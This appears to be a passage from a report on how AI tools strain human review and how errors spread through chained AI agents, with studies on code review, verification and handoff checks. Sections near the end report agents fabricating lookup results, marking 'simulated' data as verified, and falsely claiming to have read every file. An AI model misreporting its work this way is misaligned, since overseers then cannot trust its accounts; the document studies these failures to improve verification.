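The number of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer must have risen by about two-thirds, since total volume tripled while the share with such a comment roughly halved. But the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading, but this cannot be determined from the records.

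Thorough review also remained slow. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests that received a written comment took at least 63 hours from the first saved change to the end of review. This threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. Yet the equivalent figure for all pull requests fell after its peak because more of them were bypassing thorough human review, so a manager looking only at overall speed would have thought the backlog was over.

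He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and AI-written changes did not lead to disproportionately many bug fixes. Much of the earlier commenting may have caught few problems, or the AI reviewers may have made up for its loss. The researchers could not observe production failures or how hard the code will be to maintain, so some harm may have gone unmeasured. The company has no spending limits on AI tools and many new code repositories, which favour AI output, so other firms may see smaller increases in volume.

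Larger datasets come from Faros, which sells software for measuring engineering work. Its first study, from July 2025, covered over 10,000 developers on 1,255 teams. According to Faros' *Frequently Asked Questions*, the use of AI coding assistants was associated with 98% more merged pull requests and 91% longer reviews. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* draws on 22,000 developers and compares each team's quarters of lowest and highest AI use. The median wait for a first review rose by 156.6% and the median time in review by 441.5%, while merged pull requests per developer rose by 16.2%. The number of pull requests merged without any review, human or AI, rose by 31.3%. Faros warns against treating the two studies as a trend, because they cover different sets of companies.

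A small rise in output can come with a large rise in waiting. In the simple queueing model, a reviewer who goes from 80% to 90% busy handles one-eighth more work, but the average wait more than doubles. Faros took its review times from systems that track task status, so they probably include time when nobody was reading. They don't show that reviewers spent five times as long on each change. The report also includes only measures with a statistically significant relationship to AI use, so it leaves out anything that stayed the same.

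Faros attributes the delays mainly to code that arrives before it is ready for review, and recommends improving the code before it reaches review rather than adding reviewers. This may be good advice, but it is close to what the company sells. Its data look worse on quality than He and colleagues' data, with production incidents per merged pull request more than tripling. The two studies measured different outcomes, so both could be right.

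DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, is more optimistic about well-run teams. According to Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*, DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 developers and concluded that AI amplifies an organisation's existing strengths and weaknesses, and that good engineering practices protect against its downsides. Faros disputes this because it saw the same deterioration in teams with strong practices. The disagreement is hard to settle from outside, since DORA asked people about their work and Faros tracked it, and both Google and Faros have products to sell. DORA itself found in 2024 that each 25-point rise in AI adoption came with a 1.5% fall in delivery throughput and a 7.2% fall in stability, according to Dubach's *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* (2026).

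Reviewers mostly report that the load has become harder to manage. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590 more in July and August 2026. Keeping up with the volume of reviews had become harder for 56% and easier for 22%. Some 47% said it had become more common for them to review less thoroughly than they wanted, while 19% said it had become less common. Three of the four authors work at Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools, so they had no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate the problem.

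Developers who had tried using AI to help with reviewing reported slightly more difficulty managing the volume than those who had not, perhaps because people with heavy loads were more likely to try it. Yet 68% of respondents who answered questions about AI-assisted review said it made them faster, and 11% said it made them slower. Both results make sense if AI reduces the time per review (L) but increases the number of changes to review (V) by at least as much.

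Not every organisation faces this pressure. LeadDev's *Use of AI has us creating more code than we can review* (2026) describes a survey in which 29% said reviews took longer with AI, 24% said they saved time and 47% saw no change. Even among respondents whose organisations required a person to review every line of AI code, only 38% were spending more time on review than before. A firm should therefore measure its own review load and coverage before assuming it is short of review time.

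### Office work outside software

Other kinds of office work rarely leave such detailed records. In *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, Tate and Yang draw on an industry panel at Victoria University of Wellington and conversations with organisations. They describe staff who use AI to generate a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, sometimes on subjects they know little about, and send it to an expert who needs hours to correct it. The drafter used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, but Tate and Yang say these shares have now reversed.

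A reversal like this does not require any extra work per report. Suppose drafting used to take eight hours and reviewing two. If AI cuts drafting to half an hour, reviewing rises from 20% to 80% of the total time, even though it still takes two hours. The whole job takes two and a half hours instead of ten, but the drafter can now produce sixteen reports in the time one used to take, and each still needs two hours from the reviewer. In the cases Tate and Yang describe, L may also have risen, because the reviewer has to fix problems that a knowledgeable author would have avoided.

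Some reviewers told Tate and Yang that they sometimes have to "let it go". Tate and Yang also found burnout and high turnover among these experts, and warn that less experienced replacements may be readier to approve AI output. If so, a shortage of review capacity could get worse as it drives experienced reviewers away. These informal accounts do not show how common the problem is, but they describe the same fall in coverage that He and colleagues measured at the software company.

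### How review time limits the total speedup

Review also limits how much time AI can save on a single piece of work. OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses realistic tasks from 44 occupations. On the 220 tasks in its public set, an expert working without AI needed an average of 404 minutes per task. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, but an expert needed 109 minutes to assess a result.

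Patwardhan and colleagues considered an expert who tries the model once, reviews the draft and redoes the task from scratch if the draft is not good enough. Let H be the expert's unaided time, M the model's time, L the review time and w the share of drafts that are good enough. The average time is then

M + L + (1 − w)H.

Experts preferred GPT-5's work to a human expert's 39% of the time. With w = 0.39, the average time per job is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which makes the expert 1.12 times as fast as working by hand. Letting the expert try the model repeatedly raises this to 1.39. With GPT-4o, an older model whose work experts preferred 12.5% of the time, trying the model once made the job slower than doing it by hand.

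These figures depend on the quality of old models and on the assumption that the expert must redo every rejected draft completely. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates an upper limit on the speedup that depends on neither. Even if every draft were perfect, the expert would still wait 4.5 minutes for it and spend 109 minutes reviewing it, so the speedup could not exceed 404 / 113.5, or about 3.6. This applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a job that does not get faster limits the speedup of the whole.

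Newer models should get closer to this ceiling because experts will reject fewer of their drafts, but accuracy alone cannot raise it. Even a perfect model that answered instantly would reach only 3.7 if experts still spent 109 minutes on each review. In a 40-hour week, an expert could complete about 6 tasks by hand or review about 22 finished ones. If the tools produced 100, the other 78 would have to wait or go out without full review.

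The 109 minutes is a rough estimate of review time, because it comes from graders comparing several pieces of work on a task they had not seen before. The person who requested the work might be much quicker. The calculation also assumes the human expert's work needs no review. If a colleague would have spent the same 109 minutes checking that work, the ceiling would be about 4.5. The ceiling might be higher still for work that comes with good evidence, because the reviewer could check it faster.

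### Whether verification becomes the scarce resource

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) extend this argument to the whole economy in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They expect the cost of automating a task to keep falling as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, but they think the cost of verifying the result falls much less because it depends on human time and experience. As AI takes on longer and more consequential tasks, growth therefore depends more on how much of the work people can check than on how much machines can do.

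Catalini and colleagues classify work by whether machines can do it cheaply and whether people can afford to verify it. AI is most useful where both are true, and they note that its first popular uses, such as chat and short pieces of code, produced results people could check in seconds. They worry most about work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. A firm may profit from releasing such work unchecked, because other people bear part of the harm from its errors.

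The model is theoretical, and its conclusions depend on its assumptions about the two costs. The software company's experience fits the model in one respect, since output grew faster than human review and the company merged the extra work anyway. However, it relied increasingly on automated review, and the available measures showed no sudden loss of quality.

Verification takes little human time when a program can do it. For an experiment on AI-written company briefs, Lijo used a program with fixed rules to check the revenue, net income and operating margin in every finished brief against the companies' official filings. Someone has to write and maintain the program, but checking another thousand briefs then takes almost no human time. The research firm could use a similar program to catch the revenue figure taken from the wrong column. Naito leaves work of this kind out of the growth model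 because it takes so little human time.

Software is a harder case for the idea that machines can relieve the shortage. Developers already have automated tests for much of their code, yet many still struggle to keep up with reviews. Tests can show only that code does what they specify, not that anyone needed the change. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 71% said their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 56% said they spent more effort checking that a change addressed the right problem. So the claim that verification becomes scarce is most convincing for questions that only people can answer. Firms can partly control how much time their reviewers spend on anything else.

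Suppose the research firm has a program compare every figure and its year with the filing, so the reviewer only has to judge the commentary. If this takes 5 minutes a report, 200 reports need 16 hours and 40 minutes a week, and the firm can review them all in the 20 hours it already has. The reviewer would be busy 83% of the time, so in the simple queueing model a report would wait about 25 minutes. But if the firm then increased its output to 300 reports a week, it would need 25 hours of reviewing and would again be short of time.

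## How errors change as they pass from one AI tool to the next

Four tools work in turn on each report, which has so far counted as a single output that is either right or wrong, and an error can enter at any of them. Connecting tools creates three separate problems. Accumulation means that more steps give more chances for error. Propagation means that a later step uses an earlier error, as when the calculation tool works out growth from the wrong year's revenue. Concealment means that later steps make the error harder to see.

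A firm can reduce the accumulation of errors by using better tools or fewer of them. But an error that has already entered may still spread through the rest of the report and become harder to find.

### How small failure rates add up

Let p be the chance that a step is right and n the number of steps. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are right is

p^n.

With p = 0.95 and n = 10, this is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so ten tools that each work 95% of the time would produce at least one error in about 40% of runs. For the research firm's four tools, the figure would be about 19%.

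Small gains in accuracy also allow much longer chains, as Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) show in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. A chain becomes more likely than not to contain an error at 14 steps if each step is 95% accurate, and at 69 steps if each is 99% accurate.

The calculation assumes that every step has the same accuracy, that steps fail independently and that nobody corrects anything. Lin and Yeh (2026), in *meta-pipe*, get the same 60% for their own ten-stage system, which produces systematic reviews (studies that combine the existing research on a medical question). They argue that the calculation substantially overstates the problem because people can correct errors at five decision points, the statistical stages run ordinary software, and many errors do no further harm. For example, if the screening stage wrongly excludes a study, that study is absent from later stages.

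The first two points are reasonable, but the third is weaker. A missing study could change the review's conclusion, and a reader would have no obvious way to notice the omission. Lin and Yeh have not yet tested their system's accuracy, so nobody knows how far the true figure is from 60%.

The least realistic assumption is that each step's errors are independent of the others. *Maat* (2026), which proposes checks between AI agents, treats p^n as "useful only as intuition" because later agents reuse what earlier ones produced. This dependence can make a chain either more or less reliable than the formula predicts. Suppose 95 of every 100 filings are clean and every tool handles them perfectly, while the other five are bad scans on which every tool fails. The whole chain is then right 95% of the time, the same as each tool, whereas p^n would predict a lower figure.

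Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, had 19 models edit real documents from 52 professional fields and then reverse each edit. One task was to split an accounting ledger into separate files by expense type and then merge them again. A model that made no mistakes would recover the original. After ten round trips, the three strongest models had lost or altered an average of 25% of the content.

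About 80% of the damage came from occasional severe failures, each of which lowered the similarity score by at least 10 points in one round trip. Claude Opus 4.6 had a severe failure in 13.7% of first round trips. If every round trip had the same independent risk, 77% of its runs would have included a severe failure by the tenth. The actual share was 49.7%, most likely because failures clustered in the harder documents and edits. For instance, models handled Python code well but did worse with earnings statements.

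The 25% figure does not apply to a typical business system. A follow-up post, Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, describes the benchmark as a stress test with little human checking between steps. Models are also improving fast. GPT-4o preserved 14.7% of the content, while GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, preserved 71.5%.

Dependence between steps can also increase the number of errors. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total over many turns and planted errors in their earlier answers. The more errors a model saw in its own history, the more new ones it made. This effect does not change the chance of a perfect run, because it starts only after the first error, but it makes a run with one error likely to contain several. Models trained to reason in writing before answering did not show the effect. Smaller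 models also became less accurate in long conversations even when their history contained no errors, so a value of p measured on short jobs may be too high for long ones.

### How one wrong cost figure becomes a trend

The formula p^n counts every error, however small, as a failure and does not account for what later tools do with it. Suppose the company whose revenue rose from $380 million to $412 million also reported that its cost of sales rose from $250 million to $263 million. Costs rose by 5.2%, more slowly than revenue. The extraction tool gets the revenue right this time but misreads the latest cost figure as $293 million.

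The calculation tool then calculates that costs rose by (293 − 250) / 250, or 17.2%. It also calculates that gross margin, the share of revenue left after cost of sales, fell from 34.2% to 28.9%, when it actually rose to 36.2%. The drafting tool writes, "Margins came under pressure as costs grew twice as fast as revenue, reflecting higher input prices." The fourth tool sends this to the client.

The calculation tool worked correctly. The drafting tool accurately described the numbers it was given, but it added an explanation that nothing in the filing supports, and its sentence does not include the $293 million. Anyone looking at the extraction tool's table could have compared it with the filing in seconds. Someone who has only the 17.2% must find the costs for both years and repeat the calculation, and someone who has only the sentence has no number to look up. The error also takes more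 work to correct, because the growth rate, the margin and the explanation all have to change, and the sentence has to make the opposite point.

The handoff can also remove signs of doubt. If the filing was a poor scan, the extraction tool may barely have been able to tell the 6 from a 9. If it passes on only "293", the calculation tool receives a guess that looks like a clear reading. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this confidence laundering. In the paper's experiments, models were less overconfident about an earlier model's output when they also received a signal of how uncertain that model was.

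This is mainly a position paper, and its most detailed experiment used a very small model to answer general-knowledge questions. Shi and colleagues prefer a remedy that passes on part of the first model's internal state, which firms using commercial tools usually cannot access. They accept that a confidence score or a written note is enough for simple risks. A note reading "293, possibly 263" would be enough for the research firm.

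### The Hallucination Snowball

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) describe a similar example in which a false figure for Boeing's cost of goods sold becomes a statement about "significant cost headwinds". They also tried to measure how often errors survive and how easy they are to detect at each stage.

Their chain had four AI agents and closely resembled the research firm's. The first agent extracted figures from company filings, the second calculated changes and ratios, and the third wrote a narrative of 300 to 500 words. The fourth reviewed the report for internal consistency instead of sending it, and did not see the filings. The tasks came from FinanceBench, a set of 150 expert-answered questions about real filings. Ten produced no numbers that could be altered, which left 140.

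Right after the first stage, a program altered two or three figures per question, 346 in total. It changed dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points. To look for the errors in each agent's output, Singh and Pawar then used GPT-4o as a suspicious auditor with no access to sources, and a simple program that compared numbers with reference data.

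| Where Singh and Pawar looked | GPT-4o without sources | Program with reference data | Either of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| After extraction | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| After calculation | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| After writing | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| After review | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Detection fell most when raw figures became growth rates and ratios, and fell again when those became prose. The reviewing agent barely affected it.

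In a second experiment, Singh and Pawar compared five models as auditors of the first agent's output. The models detected between 51.4% (Llama 3 70B) and 87.0% (Qwen3.5-397B) of the errors. Wrong percentages were usually easier to spot than wrong dollar amounts, because a large company's costs could plausibly be 15% higher. Singh and Pawar call this limit on detection a structural ceiling. They are right that reasoning alone cannot distinguish $293 million from $263 million when both are plausible. But 87% is only the best result among these five models, so the ceiling could be higher.

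The third experiment tested checks at different points in a chain running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. With no checks, 60.7% of the wrong figures survived into the final report, and with a single check after the last agent, 58.4% did. When the same kind of check ran at every handoff and marked wrong figures for the next agent to correct, 16.2% survived. The share of reports free of planted errors was 18.6% with no checks and 68.6% with checks at every handoff. Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one.

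### What the experiments prove

The difference between 58.4% and 16.2% comes partly from the study's design. The final check could detect errors but could not correct them or send the report back, so it could not reduce the number that survived. The small improvement over having no checks is probably chance variation between runs. A real firm that found a wrong figure at the end would presumably fix it before sending out the report.

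A final check with that power might work fairly well. In the first experiment, the program with reference data still detected 67.1% of the errors at the last stage. It detected about 25 percentage points more after extraction, so checking early seems to have an advantage. But the program had better information than most firms would, since its reference data included the expert answers and the first agent's output from before the errors were added.

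The fall in detection may also overstate how much harder errors become to detect. The detection rates appear to be percentages of all 346 errors, including any that an agent dropped along the way. In the third experiment, almost 40% of the wrong figures were missing from the final report even without checks, and most of these disappeared when the agent wrote the narrative. Singh and Pawar describe 23.7% of errors in the first experiment as surviving undetected, but some of these may have gone undetected because an agent had already dropped them.

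A number can also disappear while its effects remain, as the $293 million did. The measure of survival appears to detect only the wrong number itself, so it would miss a false statement about margins that contained no figures. The experiments therefore cannot clearly separate errors that went away from errors that became invisible, and they are better evidence of how errors spread than of how they become hidden.

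Singh and Pawar also propose a formula for predicting how many errors escape. They take the share of errors that each gate (a check at a handoff) missed and multiply the three together:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 0.106.

This predicts that 10.6% of errors will pass all three gates. The gates together caught 76.9%, so 23.1% passed all three, which means the misses were not independent. An error that passed the first gate had about a 94% chance of passing the other two, presumably because all three gates compared numbers with reference data in the same way. Singh and Pawar compare their prediction with the 16.2% of errors in the final reports, which makes the formula look more accurate, but that figure is lower partly because some errors that passed every gate later disappeared on their own.

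Singh and Pawar also interpret the third gate's 89.3% miss rate as a sign that errors embedded in prose are nearly impossible to recover, but the rate doesn't show this. Judging by its margin of error, it is a share of all 346 errors, and only about a quarter of the wrong figures were still in the text when the third gate ran. The 10.7% of the original total that the gate caught could therefore be over 40% of those that remained.

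The exact rates would probably not carry over to a firm's own chain, because both test chains used small models from 2024 and 2025 and the errors were artificial. Singh and Pawar did not test changes of less than 5%, though they acknowledge such changes may be common. The research firm's original mistake, $371 million instead of $380 million, was a difference of only 2.4%. One can safely conclude only that comparing figures with a source works better before later tools have turned them into something else.

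### Where errors enter long agent runs

Singh and Pawar inserted every error after the first stage, so their experiments cannot show where errors arise naturally. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, using the logs of 95 failed runs from six systems in which several AI agents work together. For each run, they identified the earliest error that led to the failure. In the larger of their two collections, which supplied 88 of the runs, this error occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before the failure became visible was 67% of the run.

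About 42% of these errors were bad decisions by agents that had adequate information. Another 26% were fabrications, such as the result of a lookup the agent never performed. In 13 of the 95 runs, the error began while the system was setting up the task, mostly because a managing agent gave the others a garbled or different task description, so they could do everything they were asked and still answer the wrong question.

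False beliefs could last a long time. In one log that Wang and colleagues use as an example, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for information. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

In 72% of the failed runs, something in the log contradicted the error before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. One verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agents changed their next action without correcting the belief that had caused the problem.

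Wang and colleagues looked only at failed runs, so their results do not show that agents rarely correct themselves. A run in which an agent found and removed the error would probably have succeeded. An AI model did the annotation, and nobody has yet compared a sample of its judgements with human ones. In 59% of the runs that could be checked against earlier human annotations, the model's starting point for the error was within one step of the decisive mistake people had marked. Some disagreement is natural, because the decisive mistake can come after the first wrong belief.

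*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), which also used human-approved labels, found a similar pattern in coding agents. It examined 1,184 failed runs by seven models, mostly from 2025. In half of the runs, the agent had made its decisive error by step 7. The median run passed the point of no recovery at around step 12 and showed the first outward sign of trouble at around step 16. The paper defines the point of no recovery by what the agent went on to do, so a person who stepped in later might still have rescued the work. But someone who waited for a visible problem would often have stepped in after the agent had built several more steps on the error.

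### What a reader can find in the final report

Many reviewers see only the finished report. They can look for contradictions, but in the cost example the growth rate, the margin and the explanation all agree because they depend on the same $293 million. Agreement between parts of a report is good evidence that they are correct only if the parts come from separate sources.

A reader without sources may prefer the less accurate report. Singh and Pawar had an evaluator without access to the correct figures score the reports from 1 to 5 for internal consistency. Reports from the chain with checks at every handoff averaged 3.93. Those from the chain with only a final check averaged 4.44, although far more of them contained false figures. One reason is that the checks sometimes led an agent to remove a wrong number without replacing it with the right one, which left a visible gap where the other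 report had a false figure that read smoothly.

An AI tool's description of how it produced a report is not reliable. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave 12 recent models sets of files to review and compared their final reports with logs of the files they had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the agent explicitly and falsely claimed to have covered everything, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. Claude Fable 5 made the false claim in 39 of its 53 incomplete runs.

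Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58.2% of the defects that the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Smyth and colleagues used only five scenarios and designed them to demand thorough reading, so the rates may be lower on easier work. They are still a good reason not to treat a line such as "all figures checked against the filings" as evidence that a person or tool checked them.

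The software around a group of agents sometimes issues a final answer that none of them produced. Wang and colleagues searched the logs of 58 runs of one multi-agent system and found that this had happened in 25, after a content filter stopped the controlling agent. A person reading only the final answer could not have known that it didn't come from the agents.

The reviewer of the final report therefore needs both the figures and the page numbers that the research firm's extraction tool now gives. Unless "cost of sales, $293 million, page 47" appears beside the sentence about margins, the reviewer can only judge whether the sentence is plausible, however long they spend on it.

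## Checks placed between connected tools

A page number beside "$293 million" helps someone reading the finished report check the figure, but a program can use it earlier, before the calculation tool uses the figure to calculate a margin. A gate at that handoff can stop the output, correct it or send it back.

To specify a gate, a firm has to decide what input it reads, what rule it applies, what evidence it compares the input with, and what happens if the input fails. The instruction "Check the extracted numbers" specifies only the input. A usable version would compare each extracted figure with the filing itself, require it to match the number on the cited page in the column for the stated year, and return any mismatch to the extraction tool with the reason.

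Most of the gates in this section are deterministic checks, which use fixed rules or recalculation and always give the same verdict on the same input.

### Format, rules and truth

A gate can check whether an output has the correct format, complies with a business rule, or agrees with a source. An output can pass one of these tests and fail the others.

Format is the easiest thing to check. A program can confirm that the value is a number, that the currency is a recognised code and that the year is present. Large AI providers also offer a mode that forces the model's output to fit a template, but *ExtractBench* (2026) found that these modes produced no valid output for a 369-field template for US company filings. Newer models may do better, and a firm can avoid the problem by using smaller templates.

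Correct format is weak evidence that the contents are right. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting information into templates. Nearly all the output fitted the templates, but when the source was ordinary text, the best model got only 83.0% of individual values exactly right. Some of these errors were harmless, because the scoring counted "United States" as wrong where the answer was "American". But people found a similar gap in *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026), where they changed 272 of the 858 values in 100 outputs that all fitted their templates.

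*Maat* demonstrates how an output can pass a format check but fail a rule. A pricing agent gives a customer a 40% discount when the contract allows 10%. The record is complete and every field has the right type, so without a gate the next agent does the arithmetic correctly and issues the invoice. A rule that compares the discount with the contract stops the invoice.

The research firm's misread cost figure passes both kinds of check even though it is wrong. "Cost of sales, 293, US dollars, millions, page 47" has every field filled in, and it satisfies a rule that costs must be positive and below revenue. Only a comparison with page 47 reveals that the filing gives $263 million. Even this comparison would not catch a mistake in the company's own accounts, because it tests only whether the output matches the filing.

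### Testing business rules at handoffs

*Maat* also includes a test of business rules at handoffs. The software checks each handoff against stored rules, such as price limits, approved customers and tax treatment, and uses no AI model to reach its verdict. The test covered 522 trials in six simulated workflows, including insurance claims and hospital triage. Each workflow had 6 to 15 agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5. The trials used errors planted in data that the agents treated as reliable. In one insurance case, a gate stopped a payout of €1,310 when the contract supported only €810.

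The first version of the paper reported improvements in all six workflows. An audit then found that some of the scoring programs had counted any early halt as a success, even if the gate had stopped correct work. A manual review of all 94 halts found that 45 had stopped a planted error and 13 had stopped an error that nobody had planted. One was a legitimate request for help from an agent that could not determine a payout. The other 35 (37%) were false alarms.

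The results depend on how these mistakes are counted. If runs that halted without a verified error are left out, scores rose by 7.7% to 29.1% in five workflows and barely changed in software development. If those halts count as failed work, runs with gates scored worse than runs without them in four of the six workflows. The first method is too generous because it removes the gates' own errors. It also gives full marks to a run that halted on a real error, although nobody received a finished invoice. The second may be too harsh, since a person could often release a wrongly halted job quickly. The test included no such person, so it can't show how a firm that had one would have done.

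All 35 false alarms came from faults in the checking software or its rules. In eight cases, a gate reported missing data when a field was correctly empty, such as the allergy field for a patient with no allergies. In four, it compared a correct refusal to pay with the amount due on a valid claim. Another 22 arose because a stricter setting carried over from earlier trials required source references, and the software looked for them in the wrong place. The developers have since fixed these faults, but when the corrected paper came out, they had tested the fixes only on saved outputs.

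A deterministic check with a wrong rule gives the same wrong result every time, so the fault is at least easy to reproduce. *Maat* recommends starting new rules in a warning mode, where the gate records what it would have stopped but lets the work continue. The research firm could do this for a few weeks while the analyst still reads every report, then see which warnings were justified.

### Gates for the research firm

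Each of the firm's three handoffs needs a different gate.

| Handoff | Input | Rule | Evidence | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction to calculation | Each figure with its unit, year, page and quoted line | All fields present; figure is in the right row and column | The filing | Return with the reason; after two attempts, stop |
| Calculation to drafting | Growth rates and margins | Recalculation agrees; related figures reconcile; changes are within set ranges | Extracted figures and last year's report | Correct the arithmetic; hold anything else for a person |
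| Drafting to sending | Draft and recipient | Every number matches the calculations; recipient is on the client list | Calculation results and client list | Do not send |

At the first handoff, the extraction tool should pass on separate typed fields for the item, number, currency, scale and year, along with the source page, quoted line and column heading. A program can then reject a figure with no scale or a year field that doesn't contain a year. The fields must also allow "not reported", or the checks will raise false alarms, as in the example of the patient with no allergies.

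In *Show Your Work*, Nandula (2026) tested source references on 1,000 questions about US company filings. Ten models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card had to support each figure with a page reference and a word-for-word quotation. A program checked that the model had received that page, that the quotation appeared on it and that the figure appeared in the quotation. Between 16 and 167 answers per 1,000 were wrong but passed every check, depending on the model and set-up. In the simplest set-up, 57% of these had the wrong unit or scale, and 30% came from the wrong period or column of the right line. Asked about Bank of America's net change in derivatives over nine months, one model quoted the right line, which contains four numbers, but gave the wrong one.

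The research firm's original mistake, taking $371 million from the wrong column, would also pass these checks, because 371 is in the revenue row. Nandula suggests also requiring the column heading and the statement of units, and checking how they relate to the figure, but this stronger check is untested. Larger models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but a quotation containing the right digits would still not show which column they came from.

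US filings can sometimes be checked more easily because companies attach machine-readable tags to many of their figures. Nandula used these tags as the answer key. The firm could use them in its gate, or take the tagged figures directly instead of asking an AI tool to extract them. However, the tags do not cover everything in a usable form. *FinVerBench* (2026), a benchmark for checking financial statements, excluded seven of its initial 50 large companies because they had non-standard tags or missing items.

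At the second handoff, ordinary code repeats the arithmetic. This catches errors such as a calculation tool dividing by the wrong number, but not a wrong input such as the $371 million.

Comparing related figures is more informative because it brings in another number from the source. *FinVerBench* uses the rule that assets must equal liabilities plus equity. In the cost example, suppose the filing also gives a gross profit of $149 million. Revenue of $412 million minus costs of $293 million leaves $119 million, so at least one of the three figures must be wrong. The firm could catch the $371 million by comparing it with last year's report, which recorded that year's revenue as $380 million. The company may have restated its accounts since then, so someone should check the filing before rejecting a figure that doesn't match.

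Permitted ranges are less precise. The false gross margin of 28.9% is a possible margin, so a rule that margins must be below 100% would let it through. A rule that flags any change of more than five percentage points would catch it, because the margin appears to have fallen by 5.3 points, and would pass the true rise of 2.0 points. But that rule would also flag every company whose margin really had fallen that far. A range for revenue growth would miss the 11.1% figure unless the firm set it so narrowly that it flagged half its clients' holdings.

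The last gate holds the draft before it is sent and compares each number in it with the calculation results. This rule would keep the drafting tool from introducing a number of its own. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes a similar rule for an in-car assistant, which can set a route to a location only if an earlier tool result contained that location's identifier.

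Sending requires more caution than the earlier steps because it is irreversible. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) defines an action as irreversible if the software cannot restore the previous state by itself. *Atomix* (2026) tested ways of handling a workflow that fails partway through, using five causes of failure. Holding the message until the rest of the work had succeeded prevented every leak the test measured. Sending first and trying to compensate afterwards leaked messages under four of the five causes, because compensation "cannot un-send". The research firm's fourth tool should therefore put the report in an outbox. A program can release it once that exact version has passed every gate and any review the firm requires.

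### What a gate should do after a failure

A gate that recognises a wrong output can return it with a clear error message. This helps because AI agents respond much better to explicit errors than to plausible wrong values. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, introduced faults into tools used by six models. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials with no planted fault, so some of the 58.8% was probably not real detection. Telling the agents to check each result made no measurable difference.

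The number of retries needs a limit. In *StateGate* (2026), a failed gate returns a list of what is missing and reruns the previous stage, and the system stops after a set number of attempts. Retries can also lead a firm to trust wrong answers. In Nandula's tests, one retry after a failed check raised accuracy by up to 3.9 percentage points, but it never reduced the number of wrong answers that passed every check. It significantly increased that number for four of the ten models, since a retry can keep the wrong figure and find a quotation that contains it. The gate should therefore apply every rule again after a retry, and the firm should keep a record of outputs that passed only on a second attempt.

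Gates can also crash. The in-car system ignores any gate that has an internal error, so that a broken check cannot block good work. Ignoring the error might be reasonable after extraction, where later gates could still catch the problem, but it would be safer to stop the workflow if a gate fails just before an email goes to a client.

### When a check makes matters worse

Gates can raise an agent's success rate, though a gate that works as intended can still enforce a bad rule. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested gates on an AI airline agent whose booking tools would carry out any correctly formed request, even if it broke the airline's policy. Four gates raised the success rate of GPT-4o-mini, an older model, from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a larger repeat found almost the same gain. In a smaller test with GPT-5.2, which was not repeated, the rate rose from 61.2%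 to 71.6%.

Individual gates varied widely around that average. The cancellation gate was right all 161 times it blocked an action, but the baggage gate was right only 2 of 42 times. Some agents also kept repeating a blocked request without finding a permitted alternative. In a retail test where the tools already refused forbidden requests, adding gates gave no benefit. So before adding a recipient check, the research firm should find out whether its email tool already has one. It should also measure each gate separately.

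Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, gives a formula for weighing a check's successes against its false alarms. Let p be the chance that a step is right before the check. The catch rate, c, is the share of errors that the check flags, and the fix rate, r, is the share of flagged errors that the system repairs. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of correct steps that the check flags, and b is the chance that a false alarm damages correct work. After the check, the chance that the step is right becomes

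p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr.

The term p(1 − fb) represents the correct work that survives, and (1 − p)cr represents the errors that the check catches and the system repairs. Replacing p with p′ in the earlier formula, p^n, gives these results for p = 0.95 and ten steps.

| Check at each step | p′ | Chance that all ten steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.950 | 60% |
| c = r = 0.9, no false alarms | 0.991 | 91% |
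| cr = 0.15, fb = 0.025 | 0.934 | 50% |

The check in the last row makes the chain less reliable than having no check, and it doesn't have to be absurdly bad to do this. It might catch 20% of errors and fix three-quarters of those, but also flag 5% of correct steps and damage half of those it flags. The damage outweighs the repairs because there are 19 correct steps for every wrong one.

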